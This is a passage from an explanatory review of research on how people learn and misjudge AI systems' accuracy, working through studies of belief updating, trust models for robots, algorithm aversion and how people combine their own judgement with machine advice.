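A better model raises $t$. But it can also change $h$, by persuading people to hand over questions it can't answer.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models. The first can do only arithmetic, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. In their example, a user has ten questions of each type. The user correctly sees that the first model can do only arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the second can do all mathematics.

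| | Arithmetic | Single-variable calculus | Multivariable calculus | Questions handed over | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Second model | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 30 | 67% |

The second model is at least as good on every question, yet a larger share of the answers users get from it are wrong. It gives the user ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones. If a right answer is worth one dollar and a wrong one costs $c$ dollars, the user gains 10 dollars from the first model and $20 - 10c$ dollars from the second. The second is worse for the user only if a mistake costs more than a right answer is worth.

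The researchers also prove that, for any two models like these, some pattern of use will reverse their ranking, as long as the better one makes at least one mistake and the worse one gets something right. In the proof, people give the better model only a question it fails and the worse model only a question it can answer. This shows that a reversal is always possible, but not that it is likely.

Choosing which questions to ask can also make a machine useful to one person when the same machine is useless to another. In Gans's bridge analogy, a cautious person who can't see the pylons may have to stay off the bridge altogether, but someone who can see them can use the short spans and avoid the long ones.

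#### Why larger models did worse at high stakes

To see whether reversals happen with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared the answers of eight language models with what people would have expected after seeing one earlier answer. They couldn't survey people about every pair, so they used BERT to estimate these beliefs. Call the estimated belief $b$, and let $y$ be 1 if the model got the second question right and 0 if not. Each model's score, summed over 500 random pairs, was

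$$\frac{\sum \left[\,y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)\,\right]}{\sum \left[\,y + \alpha\,(1-y)\,\right]}$$

The number $\alpha$ is the cost of a mistake relative to the value of a right answer. Someone who faces this cost should use the model only if they think its chance of being right is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. If both matter equally, this threshold is 50%. If a mistake is 99 times as important, it is 99%. Four of the models scored as follows:

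| | 50% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 ranked first at the lower threshold but last at the higher one, where Alpaca, one of the smallest, ranked first. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. In one of their examples, Llama-2 correctly worked out where a footballer ended up after a series of position swaps. This made people more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, which it then got wrong.

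The result at the high threshold is weaker than it sounds because it rests on a gap of about two points, with no margin of error given. When $\alpha$ is 99, nearly all the weight falls on the questions the model got wrong, so the score is roughly 1 minus people's average belief in those wrong answers. That belief was about 61% for Alpaca and 63% for GPT-4, the models ranked first and last.

The score also doesn't reflect how many mistakes a model makes, because its denominator grows with the number of mistakes. Suppose one model gets 50 out of 100 questions wrong and people give its wrong answers, on average, a 61% chance of being right, while another gets only 10 wrong and people give those a 63% chance. The second model gets the lower score, although its users have far fewer wrong answers to wrongly trust. Someone who must be 99% confident that a model will be right before using it would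 rarely use either one if their beliefs were close to these averages.

The ranking still reflects a real effect. In the estimates, a right answer to the first question tends to raise people's belief that the model will answer the second correctly. People therefore have more confidence across all questions in a model that is right more often, including on the questions it will get wrong. This is a problem only when the model's failures come without warning signs, such as wrong answers to related questions.

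A small additional experiment suggests that people's failures are easier to predict from their other answers than language models' failures are. Respondents judged answers to chemistry questions and logic puzzles without knowing whether each came from a person or a language model. Their beliefs matched the people's actual performance better than the models'. Because respondents didn't know the source, they must have applied the same rule to both, and that rule suited people better. But the human answers came from only 15 people, and the experiment covered just two tasks.

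#### Later work

All eight models date from 2023, so the rankings are out of date. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey with current models, though MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) reports that the researchers hoped others would use their dataset as a benchmark. It also quotes Rambachan suggesting that people may get better at predicting language models as they use them more. If so, the human generalisation function in 2026 may differ from the one in the dataset.

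Later research has used the idea more than the data. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a few exam questions are enough to test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, a person who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme can almost certainly recognise one. In the two-by-two table, the cell for a right explanation and a wrong application is nearly empty, so seeing a person explain a concept correctly should raise belief that they can apply it correctly to nearly 100%.

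That cell was far from empty for the seven language models tested, which included GPT-4o. The models correctly defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed to produce an example of it 40% of the time. They were wrong about whether something was an example about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These models are out of date, and newer ones may well have closed much of the gap between defining concepts and using them, but the argument about people doesn't depend on these models. It is reasonable to expect a nearly empty cell for a human student, but anyone who expects the same of a machine should first check that it makes similar mistakes.

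People also generalise from one machine to another. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which an error by one AI affected people's views of other AI systems more than a comparable human error affected their views of other people. It proposes that this happens because people see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. A company's reputation for accuracy may therefore depend partly on its competitors' errors.

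A better machine can also lead to worse results because people put in less effort when using it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited time who can either work carefully on a few projects with an AI's help or rush through many. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a larger AI always improves their joint results. If the worker overestimates it, they cut back too far on each project, and over some range of sizes a larger AI makes the results worse. Underestimating the AI only slows the improvement. This result is theoretical, and how often it happens in practice depends on how far real workers overestimate their tools.

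### Learning a pattern of errors

People who regularly use a machine see many of its answers and may work out where it fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Beyond Accuracy* with a game in which Mechanical Turk workers inspected objects on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin classified each object as defective or not. Workers could accept its answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that found the correct answer but earned them nothing. With these payments, accepting is worthwhile only if Marvin has more than an 80% chance of being right.

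The researchers made up the rule for defects at random, so workers couldn't learn to spot defects themselves. They could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong, for instance on all small circles.

After Marvin made an error on a small red circle, for example, one worker stopped trusting it on small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones. The worker made most of their bad decisions before about round 45, when they had nearly worked out that colour didn't matter.

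If objects differ in size, colour and shape, a single error on a small red circle fits eight simple rules for when Marvin fails, including "small things", "red things", "small circles" and "everything". An error on a small blue circle rules out the four that mention red. If Marvin then gets a large blue circle and a small red square right, only "small circles" is left. With a fourth feature, the first error would fit 16 rules, and workers did earn less when the objects had more features.

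They also earned less when the pattern had two parts, such as "red squares or small circles", than when it had one. This is close to what Anthis and colleagues later called clarity. Bansal and colleagues conclude that if two AIs are equally accurate, the one whose errors are easier to learn can be more useful to people.

Randomness made learning harder, but how much harder depended greatly on where the random errors fell. In some versions of the game, Marvin failed on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and no others, and the share of workers making the best choice still rose towards 100%. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, the share stayed close to 50%.

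Bayes' rule helps to explain the difference. If Marvin never fails outside the rule, each error eliminates every rule that doesn't cover it. If Marvin sometimes fails outside the rule, an error only multiplies the odds of a rule that covers it, relative to one that doesn't, by 0.85/0.15, or about six. Stray errors also reduced the average gain from accepting Marvin's verdict on an object outside the rule from 4 cents to 1. Some workers may have understood the pattern and still decided that the gain wasn't worth the risk of losing 16 cents.

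Each version had only 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This probably also removed some who tried and failed, which would make the patterns look easier to learn than they were.

The game suggests that people can correct a bad first generalisation if they get feedback every time and the errors follow a simple rule. Chatbot users rarely have either condition. Their questions don't come with a short list of features. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models often failed one version of a question while solving three others that differed only in details.

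What people learn about one version of a machine can also mislead them when the machine changes. Bansal and colleagues cite their own earlier experiments, in which people could earn less after an AI was updated to a more accurate version if the new version made new kinds of errors. Suppose Marvin fails on small circles, which are 10% of the objects, and a worker has learned to accept its answers on everything else. The worker earns 3.6 cents per object on average. An update then fixes the small circles but makes Marvin fail on red squares, which are 5% of the objects. Marvin's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but the worker's average earnings fall to 2.6 cents per object until they notice the change.

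## How expectations change with experience

The workers who inspected objects with Marvin had to learn about one machine doing one task, whereas a chatbot user typically sees a few results on each of many tasks. The user has to decide how much a run of grammar mistakes should change their expectations of the chatbot's travel advice. The multi-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues tracked people's beliefs in this situation answer by answer.

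### One assistant with three levels of accuracy

The 240 participants, all American adults, worked with what looked like a single AI assistant, but the researchers had scripted its answers. In each set of ten trials, it got three right when checking grammar, six when planning travel and nine when answering questions about pictures. Its errors came at random points, and the order of the tasks varied between participants.

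On each of the 7,200 trials, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

To judge these estimates, the researchers calculated how far Bayes' rule would have moved the belief on each trial. Let $m_{t-1}$ be the Bayesian belief before trial $t$, $n$ the strength of the person's prior, and $f_t$ the result (1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong). The Bayesian change is

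$$\frac{f_t - m_{t-1}}{n+t}$$

The strength of a prior comes from what people said they would believe after an imagined success or failure. For someone who starts at 80% with a strength of 9, a wrong first answer should lower the belief by 0.80/10, or 8 percentage points. The table continues the example with invented reports from a person who changes their belief about half as much as Bayes' rule requires.

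| AI's answer | Bayesian change | Bayesian belief | Reported change | Reported belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −8.0 | 72.0% | −4 | 76% |
| Right | +2.5 | 74.5% | +1 | 77% |
| Wrong | −6.2 | 68.3% | −3 | 74% |

The actual participants behaved much like this on average, with reported changes 0.52 times the size of the Bayesian ones. Psychologists use the term conservatism for changing a belief in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule requires. Ward Edwards described it in 1968, in experiments unrelated to AI.

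Biswas and colleagues calculated the slope of 0.52 after subtracting each person's average change within a task, so it mainly measures how differently beliefs changed after right and wrong answers. Someone who lowered their estimate by three points after every grammar answer, right or wrong, would end up closer to the truth but have a slope of zero.

Slow updating also explains only part of the error that remains after ten trials. If the person in the example sees the AI get three of ten grammar answers right, Bayes' rule would lower their belief from 80% to 54%. If they update only half that much, they end at 67%, which is 37 points above the AI's true accuracy of 30%. Slow updating accounts for 13 of those points. The other 24 would remain even if someone with the same prior followed Bayes' rule exactly.

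### Carrying beliefs into the next task

People whose opinion of the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an opinion about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider any such carry-over irrational, but how much is rational depends on how closely a person thinks the AI's abilities are linked.

Imagine a user who believes that any AI is either good at a task (90% right) or bad at it (30% right), with equal chances, and so expects 60% on both grammar and travel. The user also believes that an AI that is bad at one task has a 65% chance of being bad at the other. After watching it get three of ten grammar answers right, the user can be almost certain that it is bad at grammar. The expected accuracy on travel should then be

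$$0.35 \times 90\% + 0.65 \times 30\% = 51\%$$

The user's belief about grammar fell by 30 points and their belief about travel by 9, so three tenths of the change carried over, which equals the correlation the user assumed between the two abilities. In general, if a person expects the same average accuracy and the same spread on two tasks, and assumes a linear relationship between them, the share that should carry over equals the assumed correlation. Resetting to 60% would be rational only for someone who assumed a correlation of zero.

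So the participants' carry-over could be rational, if it is real. Some of it might only reflect differences between optimists and pessimists, since an optimist will tend to give high ratings at the end of one task and the start of the next whatever the AI does. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the carry-over shrank from about 3 points in 10 to 0.4, which was not statistically significant.

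However, that comparison is biased the other way and can hide a real carry-over. Each person contributed just two transitions, and the starting belief for the second task is part of both. If that belief is unusually high by chance, it raises the belief at the end of the second task but makes the starting belief for the third task look low by comparison.

The random order of tasks gives better evidence, because optimists and pessimists were equally likely to have just finished the task on which the AI did best. Each 10 points of actual accuracy on the previous task raised the prior for the next task by 0.9 points. Someone who had just seen the AI get nine of ten picture questions right therefore started the next task with a prior about 5 points higher than someone who had just seen it get three of ten grammar questions right.

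A rough calculation suggests that this is consistent with the original estimate. For people whose priors have a strength of 10, those two records should move beliefs 30 points apart under Bayes' rule, or 15 points if people update at half the Bayesian rate. A 5-point difference at the start of the next task means that about a third of the 15-point gap carried over.

Whether a third is too much depends on how closely the abilities of real systems are correlated. This experiment can't measure that correlation, because the researchers chose the accuracies. In the trivia experiment, people assumed stronger correlations for AI than the scores justified.

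### Disposition, confidence and delegation

People's general attitude to automation had a larger effect on their starting beliefs than the AI's recent record did. Before the experiment, participants completed a questionnaire that measured their propensity to trust automation on a five-point scale. Each extra point on that scale was associated with a prior 8.4 points higher, compared with a 5-point difference between people who had just watched the AI do very well and people who had just watched it do badly.

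People who scored higher on a test of AI literacy also had higher priors, and controlling for literacy reduced the effect of trust only to 7.3 points. Biswas and colleagues' description of the priors as held before any feedback fits only those from the first task. The other two thirds of the priors in the analysis came after one or two tasks with the same AI. The effect of disposition may therefore reflect both the expectations people brought to the experiment and how they interpreted what they saw in it.

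Beliefs then affected whether people let the AI answer. When the researchers analysed belief and self-confidence together, each extra 10 points of belief in the AI multiplied the odds of delegating by about 1.21, and each extra 10 points of self-confidence multiplied them by about 0.86. (The paper's introduction says that confidence had no effect once beliefs were taken into account, but its results show a clear one.)

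For someone with a 50% chance of delegating to the AI, raising their belief in the AI by 20 points would raise that chance to 59%, and raising their self-confidence by 20 points would lower it to 42%. If both rose by 20 points, the chance would hardly change, as we would expect if people compare the AI with themselves.

The comparison is loose, though. A person who always chose whichever of the two seemed more likely to be right would switch completely as soon as that was the AI. Some participants may have wanted to do the task themselves, and the sliders may not have measured their beliefs exactly.

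### Reports that didn't move

*The Belief Update Gate*, a later reanalysis of this experiment by Biswas and colleagues, complicates the finding of conservatism. The reported belief didn't change at all in 67.3% of trials, and it changed by less than five points in another 9%. The overall slope, 0.494 in this analysis, therefore averages many trials with no change and fewer with substantial changes. Among the reports that changed, the slope was 0.949, close to what Bayes' rule requires.

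People who learn in different ways could give the same reports, so the reports don't show that people either ignore an answer or learn from it perfectly. Suppose two people start at 80% and see four errors in a row. For simplicity, assume that each error should lower their belief by 5 points.

| | Start | 1st error | 2nd error | 3rd error | 4th error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person's belief | 80% | 77.5% | 75% | 72.5% | 70% |
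| Second person's belief | 80% | 80% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| What both report | 80% | 80% | 75% | 75% | 70% |

Suppose two people report their beliefs on a slider. The first learns from every error at half the Bayesian rate, but moves the slider only when their belief is 5 points away from their last report. The second ignores every other error and learns fully from the rest. Both people's reports move by half the Bayesian amount on average, and by the full amount when they move at all. The average over all trials hides that the second person sometimes learns at the full rate. The average over only the reports that moved makes the first person look like a perfect Bayesian, because it includes only the trials where their gradual change in belief had grown large enough to report.

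A researcher could tell the two apart by offering them a choice after the first error: win a prize if the AI's next answer is right, or take a 79% chance of winning the same prize. The first person, who now puts the AI's chance of being right at 77.5%, should take the 79% chance. The second, who still puts it at 80%, should bet on the AI.

People were more likely to change their reports after a surprising result, such as the AI failing after they had rated it highly. They were also more likely to change them early in a task, doing so about 37% of the time on each of the first three trials and roughly 30% of the time after that. Both patterns fit people who report only changes that seem large enough to be worth reporting, since under Bayes' rule each new answer shifts an estimate less as answers accumulate. They also fit people who pay attention at first and then get bored.

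Some people never moved the slider in all 30 trials, even though their first estimates were off by about 30 points on average, much like everyone else's. By the end of a task, the others had reduced their error to 21 points, while theirs was still 30.

The reanalysis also fitted 18 models to each person's ten reports on each task. Among the 13 models that could generate a whole sequence of reports, the most frequent winner, best for 36% of the sequences, was one in which the belief never changes. Next, at 26%, was a model in which good and bad news have different effects:

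$$b_t = b_{t-1} + \alpha\,(f_t - b_{t-1})$$

Here $b_t$ is the belief after trial $t$, and $\alpha$ takes one value when the AI does better than expected and another when it does worse. Unlike updating a Beta distribution, this rule gives a new result the same weight however many results came before it. Standard Bayesian updating was the best model for 1% of the sequences.

These labels don't identify types of people reliably, because ten reports are too few to show how someone learns. The scoring method also penalises models for every number they have to fit, which favours a model with nothing to fit. When the researchers generated artificial reports from a known model and repeated the comparison, the correct model scored best 60% of the time if it was the one with no change, 40% if it was the one with good and bad news, and between 4% and 16% for four of the other models.

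### Models of trust in robots

Engineers model how trust changes so that a robot might estimate its supervisor's trust and slow down or ask for help before the supervisor loses patience. These models usually predict trust ratings, which can change even when the accuracy a person expects stays the same.

Guo and Yang's Beta model gives successes and failures different weights. They tested it on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' warnings of possible threats. Each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang estimated typical starting values and weights from the other 38 people, then adjusted them using that person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that.

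OPTIMo, which Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek published in 2015, also uses the supervisor's behaviour. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes a study in which 21 roboticists supervised a simulated drone as it followed coastlines, roads and forest paths. They could take over the steering at any time, press buttons to report whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and rate their trust after each session of about a minute. These ratings were much more closely related to takeovers than to the drone's own record of its failures.

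Every few seconds, OPTIMo first predicts a new level of trust $t_k$ from the previous level and the robot's performance $p_k$, which runs from 0 (failing) to 1 (working):

$$t_k = t_{k-1} + \omega_b + \omega_p\,p_k + \omega_d\,(p_k - p_{k-1})$$

The three $\omega$ values differ from person to person. The model predicts a range of possible trust levels, then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to those that best explain what the supervisor did. For example, if the supervisor has just grabbed the controls, high trust becomes less likely.

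With one participant's fitted values, trust rises by 0.64 points out of 100 for every three seconds the robot works well and falls by 0.89 points for every three seconds of continued failure. At these rates, trust holds steady only if the robot works 58% of the time. Trust would climb towards 100 for a robot that worked 70% of the time and sink towards zero for one that worked half the time. In the Beta model, trust in either robot would instead settle at a level in between, because each new result counts for less as the record grows.

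The table gives the fit of both models and of an older one, which Lee and Moray published in 1992. The errors are on a scale where trust runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Inputs | How trust changes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Yang | Successes and failures, occasional ratings | Weighted counts of successes and failures | 0.072 (39 people) |
| OPTIMo | Performance, takeovers, button presses, occasional ratings | Linear change, corrected by the person's behaviour | 0.09 (one person); 0.139 (39 people, no behaviour) |
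| Lee and Moray | Previous trust, performance, failures | Weighted sum | 0.101 (39 people) |

The comparison across the 39 people is an unfair test of OPTIMo because the drone data didn't include the behaviour that the model uses as input. Guo and Yang therefore ran it on performance alone, which probably let its linear rule drift as just described. The result suggests that the Beta model's diminishing changes are more realistic than a linear rule, but it doesn't show which model is better when data on takeovers is available.

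A low error also doesn't prove that a model has captured how people learn. If ratings rarely change, a model can do well by repeating the last one. In the multi-task experiment, that method would have predicted the exact value of the next rating two thirds of the time. It would be useful to know how much each trust model improves on this method.

People differed widely here too, in ways that averages hide. Most of the 39 participants followed the Beta model reasonably well, but Guo and Yang also found "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout. Four participants reported almost no trust on nearly every trial. A disbeliever might have a low and very strong prior, or might use the scale to express a dislike of drones unrelated to their accuracy.

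The basic Beta model also cannot represent error profiles, since it gives every success the same weight and every failure the same weight. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) replaces success and failure with a continuous score for performance at each moment of a task. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) lets the change in trust depend on the object the robot handles. Its robot clears a table, and a success with a water bottle can affect trust differently from a success with a wine glass. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) mentions another approach, which predicts trust separately for different tasks. Models of this kind are better suited to chatbot users, because they can represent someone who trusts a system with grammar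 but not with travel.

### First impressions

If people updated a Beta distribution by Bayes' rule, the order in which they saw a machine's successes and failures wouldn't affect their final belief. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) tested whether order matters in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*. They showed people 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals, each with a label that supposedly came from an AI. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and others all the wrong ones. About half had studied entomology, and the rest knew little about it. Participants rated their trust in the AI after every five photographs and estimated its accuracy at the end.

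The order in which people saw right and wrong labels made a difference only to those who knew about insects. Among these people, those who saw the right labels first reported more trust on average, but their trust fell steeply between the first rating and the last. Those who saw the wrong labels first reported low trust throughout. Nourani and colleagues conclude that experts who see right labels first can adjust their trust to what they see later, while those who see wrong labels first remain distrustful.

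The trust ratings alone don't support this conclusion, because a perfect Bayesian would produce a similar pattern. Here is what Ruth, whose prior amounts to 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones, should expect of the AI at three points:

| | After 5 labels | After 20 labels | After 40 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels first | 87% | 90% | 54% |
| Wrong labels first | 53% | 27% | 54% |

Her average is higher when the right labels come first. Her belief falls by 33 points between the first and last ratings in that order, and rises by 1 point when the wrong labels come first. She learns from every label even after a bad start, but comparing only those two ratings could suggest that she had stopped learning.

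The final estimates of accuracy are better evidence, since Ruth's would be 54% whatever the order of the labels. The experts' estimates were significantly higher when they had seen the correct labels first, so their first impressions lasted. Suspecting that the AI had changed along the way wouldn't explain this, because someone who suspected it should give more weight to the recent labels and so think better of an AI that started badly and improved.

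Some experts' comments suggest that they noticed the improvement but discounted it. One wrote that the AI got much better towards the end, but by then "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous". This person may have decided after the early errors that the AI didn't really understand insects, and that its later successes were luck. Early errors may also have changed how people judged the later labels. Participants had to decide for themselves whether each label was right, so an expert who already distrusted the AI might have rejected a correct label when unsure.

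The novices overestimated the AI's accuracy in both orders, probably because they couldn't spot many of the errors. People who can't tell right answers from wrong ones learn little about the AI's accuracy from seeing its answers, so they have no reason to move far from their prior. Most people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject are in the same position. Participants in the multi-task experiment saw the correct answer after every trial, so their beliefs probably changed faster than those of ordinary users would.

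### Blaming one system for another's errors

Beliefs can also carry over from one machine to another. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues (2024) in which people used several algorithms for different prediction tasks. After one algorithm performed poorly, people were less willing to use the others, even though the algorithms were unrelated. In another experiment, by Manoli and colleagues (2025), people saw either an AI or a person behave harmfully. Distrust of the AI spread to AI systems in general more than distrust of the person spread to other people.

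The earlier argument about carrying beliefs between tasks also applies here. Suppose again that each AI is either 90% or 30% accurate, and that if one system is bad, there is a 65% chance that the next is also bad. Learning that the first is bad should then lower the expected accuracy of the second from 60% to 51%. If people vary more independently, so that one bad adviser means only a 55% chance that the next is bad, learning that the first person is bad should lower the expected accuracy of the second only to 57%. A rational observer with these beliefs would therefore lower their expectations three times as much for the next machine as for the next person.

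There are reasons to think machines resemble each other more than people do. Many products run on the same underlying model, and companies train their models on much of the same text. In *Humanity's First Exam*, most of the models failed the same version of one spatial puzzle, so a user who saw one chatbot fail it would have been right to doubt the others on it. But two systems can fail some of the same questions and still differ in overall accuracy. A user who gives up on a good chatbot because a bad one invented a court case may be wrongly assuming that the two are similarly accurate.

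To show that people spread blame too far across systems, researchers would need to compare the correlation people assume between the systems with the correlation in their actual results. The experiment on harmful behaviour doesn't allow this comparison because it measured moral distrust. Someone may reasonably think that an AI is accurate and still not want to deal with it.

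## How expectations shape the use of AI advice

If a machine gives the answer a person already had in mind, the person will probably keep that answer whether or not they trust the machine. Their expectations about the machine's errors matter more when the two disagree, because they then have to decide which is more likely to be wrong.

### Combining one's own judgement with advice

Suppose you are 70% sure of your answer to a yes-or-no question, and a machine that you think is 80% accurate gives the opposite answer. Exactly one of you is right. Beforehand, there was a 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 chance that the machine would be right and you wrong, and a 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 chance of the reverse. In every other case you would have agreed. The machine's answer is therefore right with probability 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. If $p$ is your confidence in your own answer and $m$ is the accuracy you expect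 of the machine, the rule is

$$P(\text{machine right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{m(1-p)}{m(1-p) + p(1-m)}$$

If you think the machine is only 65% accurate, the figure falls to 44% and you should keep your own answer. The formula gives more than 50% whenever $m$ is greater than $p$, so the best policy is to follow whichever of you is more likely to be right. Only the level of your prior affects a single decision, and its strength matters only once you see the machine make mistakes.

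The rule assumes that your errors and the machine's are independent, but a blurred photograph could easily mislead you both. If $w$ is the chance that you are both wrong, the probability that the machine is right when you disagree becomes

$$\frac{1-p-w}{(1-p-w) + (1-m-w)}$$

With your confidence at 70% and the machine's accuracy at 80%, this gives:

| Chance that both are wrong | Machine right if you disagree | Both right if you agree |
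|---|---|---|
| 6% (independent errors) | 63% | 90% |
| 15% | 75% | 81% |
| 20% (the machine errs only when you do) | 100% | 78% |

When a person and an AI tend to make the same errors, their agreement is less reassuring, and their disagreement is stronger evidence that the more accurate of the two is right. Shared errors therefore change how sure you should be of an answer, though not whose answer you should choose. This matters to a doctor deciding whether to order another test.

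The accuracy in the formula must also be the machine's accuracy on questions like the one at hand. A machine that is right 80% of the time overall may be right only 60% of the time on questions where you are 70% sure of your answer. In that case, keeping your own answer is the better choice.

A wrong belief about a machine's accuracy may only slightly reduce your own. Suppose your confidence varies evenly between 50% and 100% from question to question and always matches your chance of being right, while the machine has an 80% chance of being right on every question. If you know this and use the machine's answer whenever your confidence is below 80%, you will get 84% of the questions right. If you think the machine is 65% accurate, you will overrule it too often, and if you think it is 95% accurate, you will overrule it too rarely, but in both cases you will still get about 82% right. In this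 example, the loss in accuracy is the square of the error in your belief (0.15² = 0.0225), so an error of 5 percentage points would lower your accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Correcting people's expectations may therefore make their beliefs much more accurate without improving their decisions much.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which a total of nearly 2,400 people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. In the first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done relative to their classmates. Depending on their group, they first saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, 15 of their own, both, or neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus, which was $1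 for each of ten forecasts that came within 5 percentiles of the truth.

In *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. People who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*. The aversion is a reaction to seeing the model err, but other researchers have often cited *Algorithm aversion* as if it had found a general distrust of algorithms.

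Bayes' rule can produce this reaction. Suppose someone expects the model to earn the bonus on 80% of forecasts, a belief with a strength of 5, and expects to earn it on 60% themselves, a belief with a strength of 60. They then see the model succeed on 6 of 15 forecasts, while they succeed on 4. Their estimate for the model falls to 10/20, or 50%, and their estimate for themselves falls to 40/75, or 53%. They therefore choose themselves, although the model succeeded more often. If both beliefs had a strength of 60, their estimate for the model would be 72%, and they would choose it.

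The trivia experiment by Markelle Kelly and colleagues supports half of this explanation, since people hardly revised their estimates of their own scores. People were also averse to the model when the alternative was an anonymous stranger, so the explanation also requires a strong prior about other people, which is plausible after a lifetime of dealing with them. Choosing the human would still be a mistake, because the model outperformed the humans in every study, but the mistake would be in the prior.

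The payment rule may also explain why people chose the human forecast, even if they did not dislike machines. A forecaster who always misses by 10 percentiles has half the average error of one who is exactly right half the time and otherwise misses by 40, but only the second ever earns a bonus. Someone who expects people's forecasts to vary widely but sometimes be exactly right could therefore sensibly choose the human while agreeing that the model is better on average. One of the later studies asked participants how many forecasts they and the model would each get exactly right. But participants in all five studies answered such questions only after choosing, so they may have adjusted their stated beliefs to justify the choice.

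To show that people dislike machines for reasons other than expected performance, researchers would need to find people who expect to earn more with the model and still reject it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report three studies that come close to this. People would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A slight modification can't change the accuracy much, so people seem to want some control for its own sake. Some of them may also have hoped to catch the algorithm's worst errors.

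Expected accuracy probably explains some, but not all, of people's preferences between AI and human advice. *Who resists algorithmic advice?* reports four studies with 2,450 people, in which those who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more willing to take an AI's advice over a human's. The paper attributes only part of this difference to their expecting the AI to be more accurate.

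#### How far people move towards advice

Logg and colleagues studied people who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. The true weight was 164 pounds. The researchers told some participants that the estimate came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those earlier guesses.

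The researchers measured how much weight people gave the advice by how far they moved towards it. If the advice is 163 pounds, someone who changes their guess from 140 to 150 has moved 10 of the 23 pounds, or 43% of the way. On average, people moved 45% of the way when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. Since the advice was the same number in both cases, the difference must come from what they believed or felt about its source.

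For numerical estimates with independent errors, the counterpart of the yes-or-no rule is to weight each estimate by the inverse of its expected squared error. If $\sigma_{\text{own}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{adv}}$ are the typical sizes of your error and the adviser's, you should move towards the advice by the fraction

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{adv}}^2}$$

A weight of 45% then implies that people expected the algorithm's typical error to be about 1.1 times their own. A weight of 30% implies that they expected the human average's error to be about 1.5 times their own. A modest difference in expected accuracy could therefore explain why people gave the algorithm more weight. Both expectations were too pessimistic, since the advice was the average of 415 guesses and was off by one pound. These weights are averages, though, and may not describe any individual.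 An average of 30% could also come from three people in ten adopting the advice completely and the rest ignoring it.

The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly make forecasts also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Both findings fit the rule if people think highly of their own judgement. Together, the two sets of studies suggest that people start with a high opinion of algorithms but hold it weakly.

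### Telling people how accurate the AI is

The lie-detection experiment tested what happens when people learn an AI's true accuracy. Its 545 participants guessed who was telling the truth in the five game-show transcripts, then saw the AI's guesses and could switch to them, with $3 at stake on a randomly chosen transcript. The researchers had selected the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five, and they told about half of the participants how many it had got right.

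| AI's accuracy | Disclosed? | Transcripts on which people switched | Right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | 30% | 25% |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | 25% | 25% |
| 40% | No | 24% | 40% | 38% |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | 42% | 44% |
| 60% | No | 25% | 37% | 48% |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | 36% | 46% |

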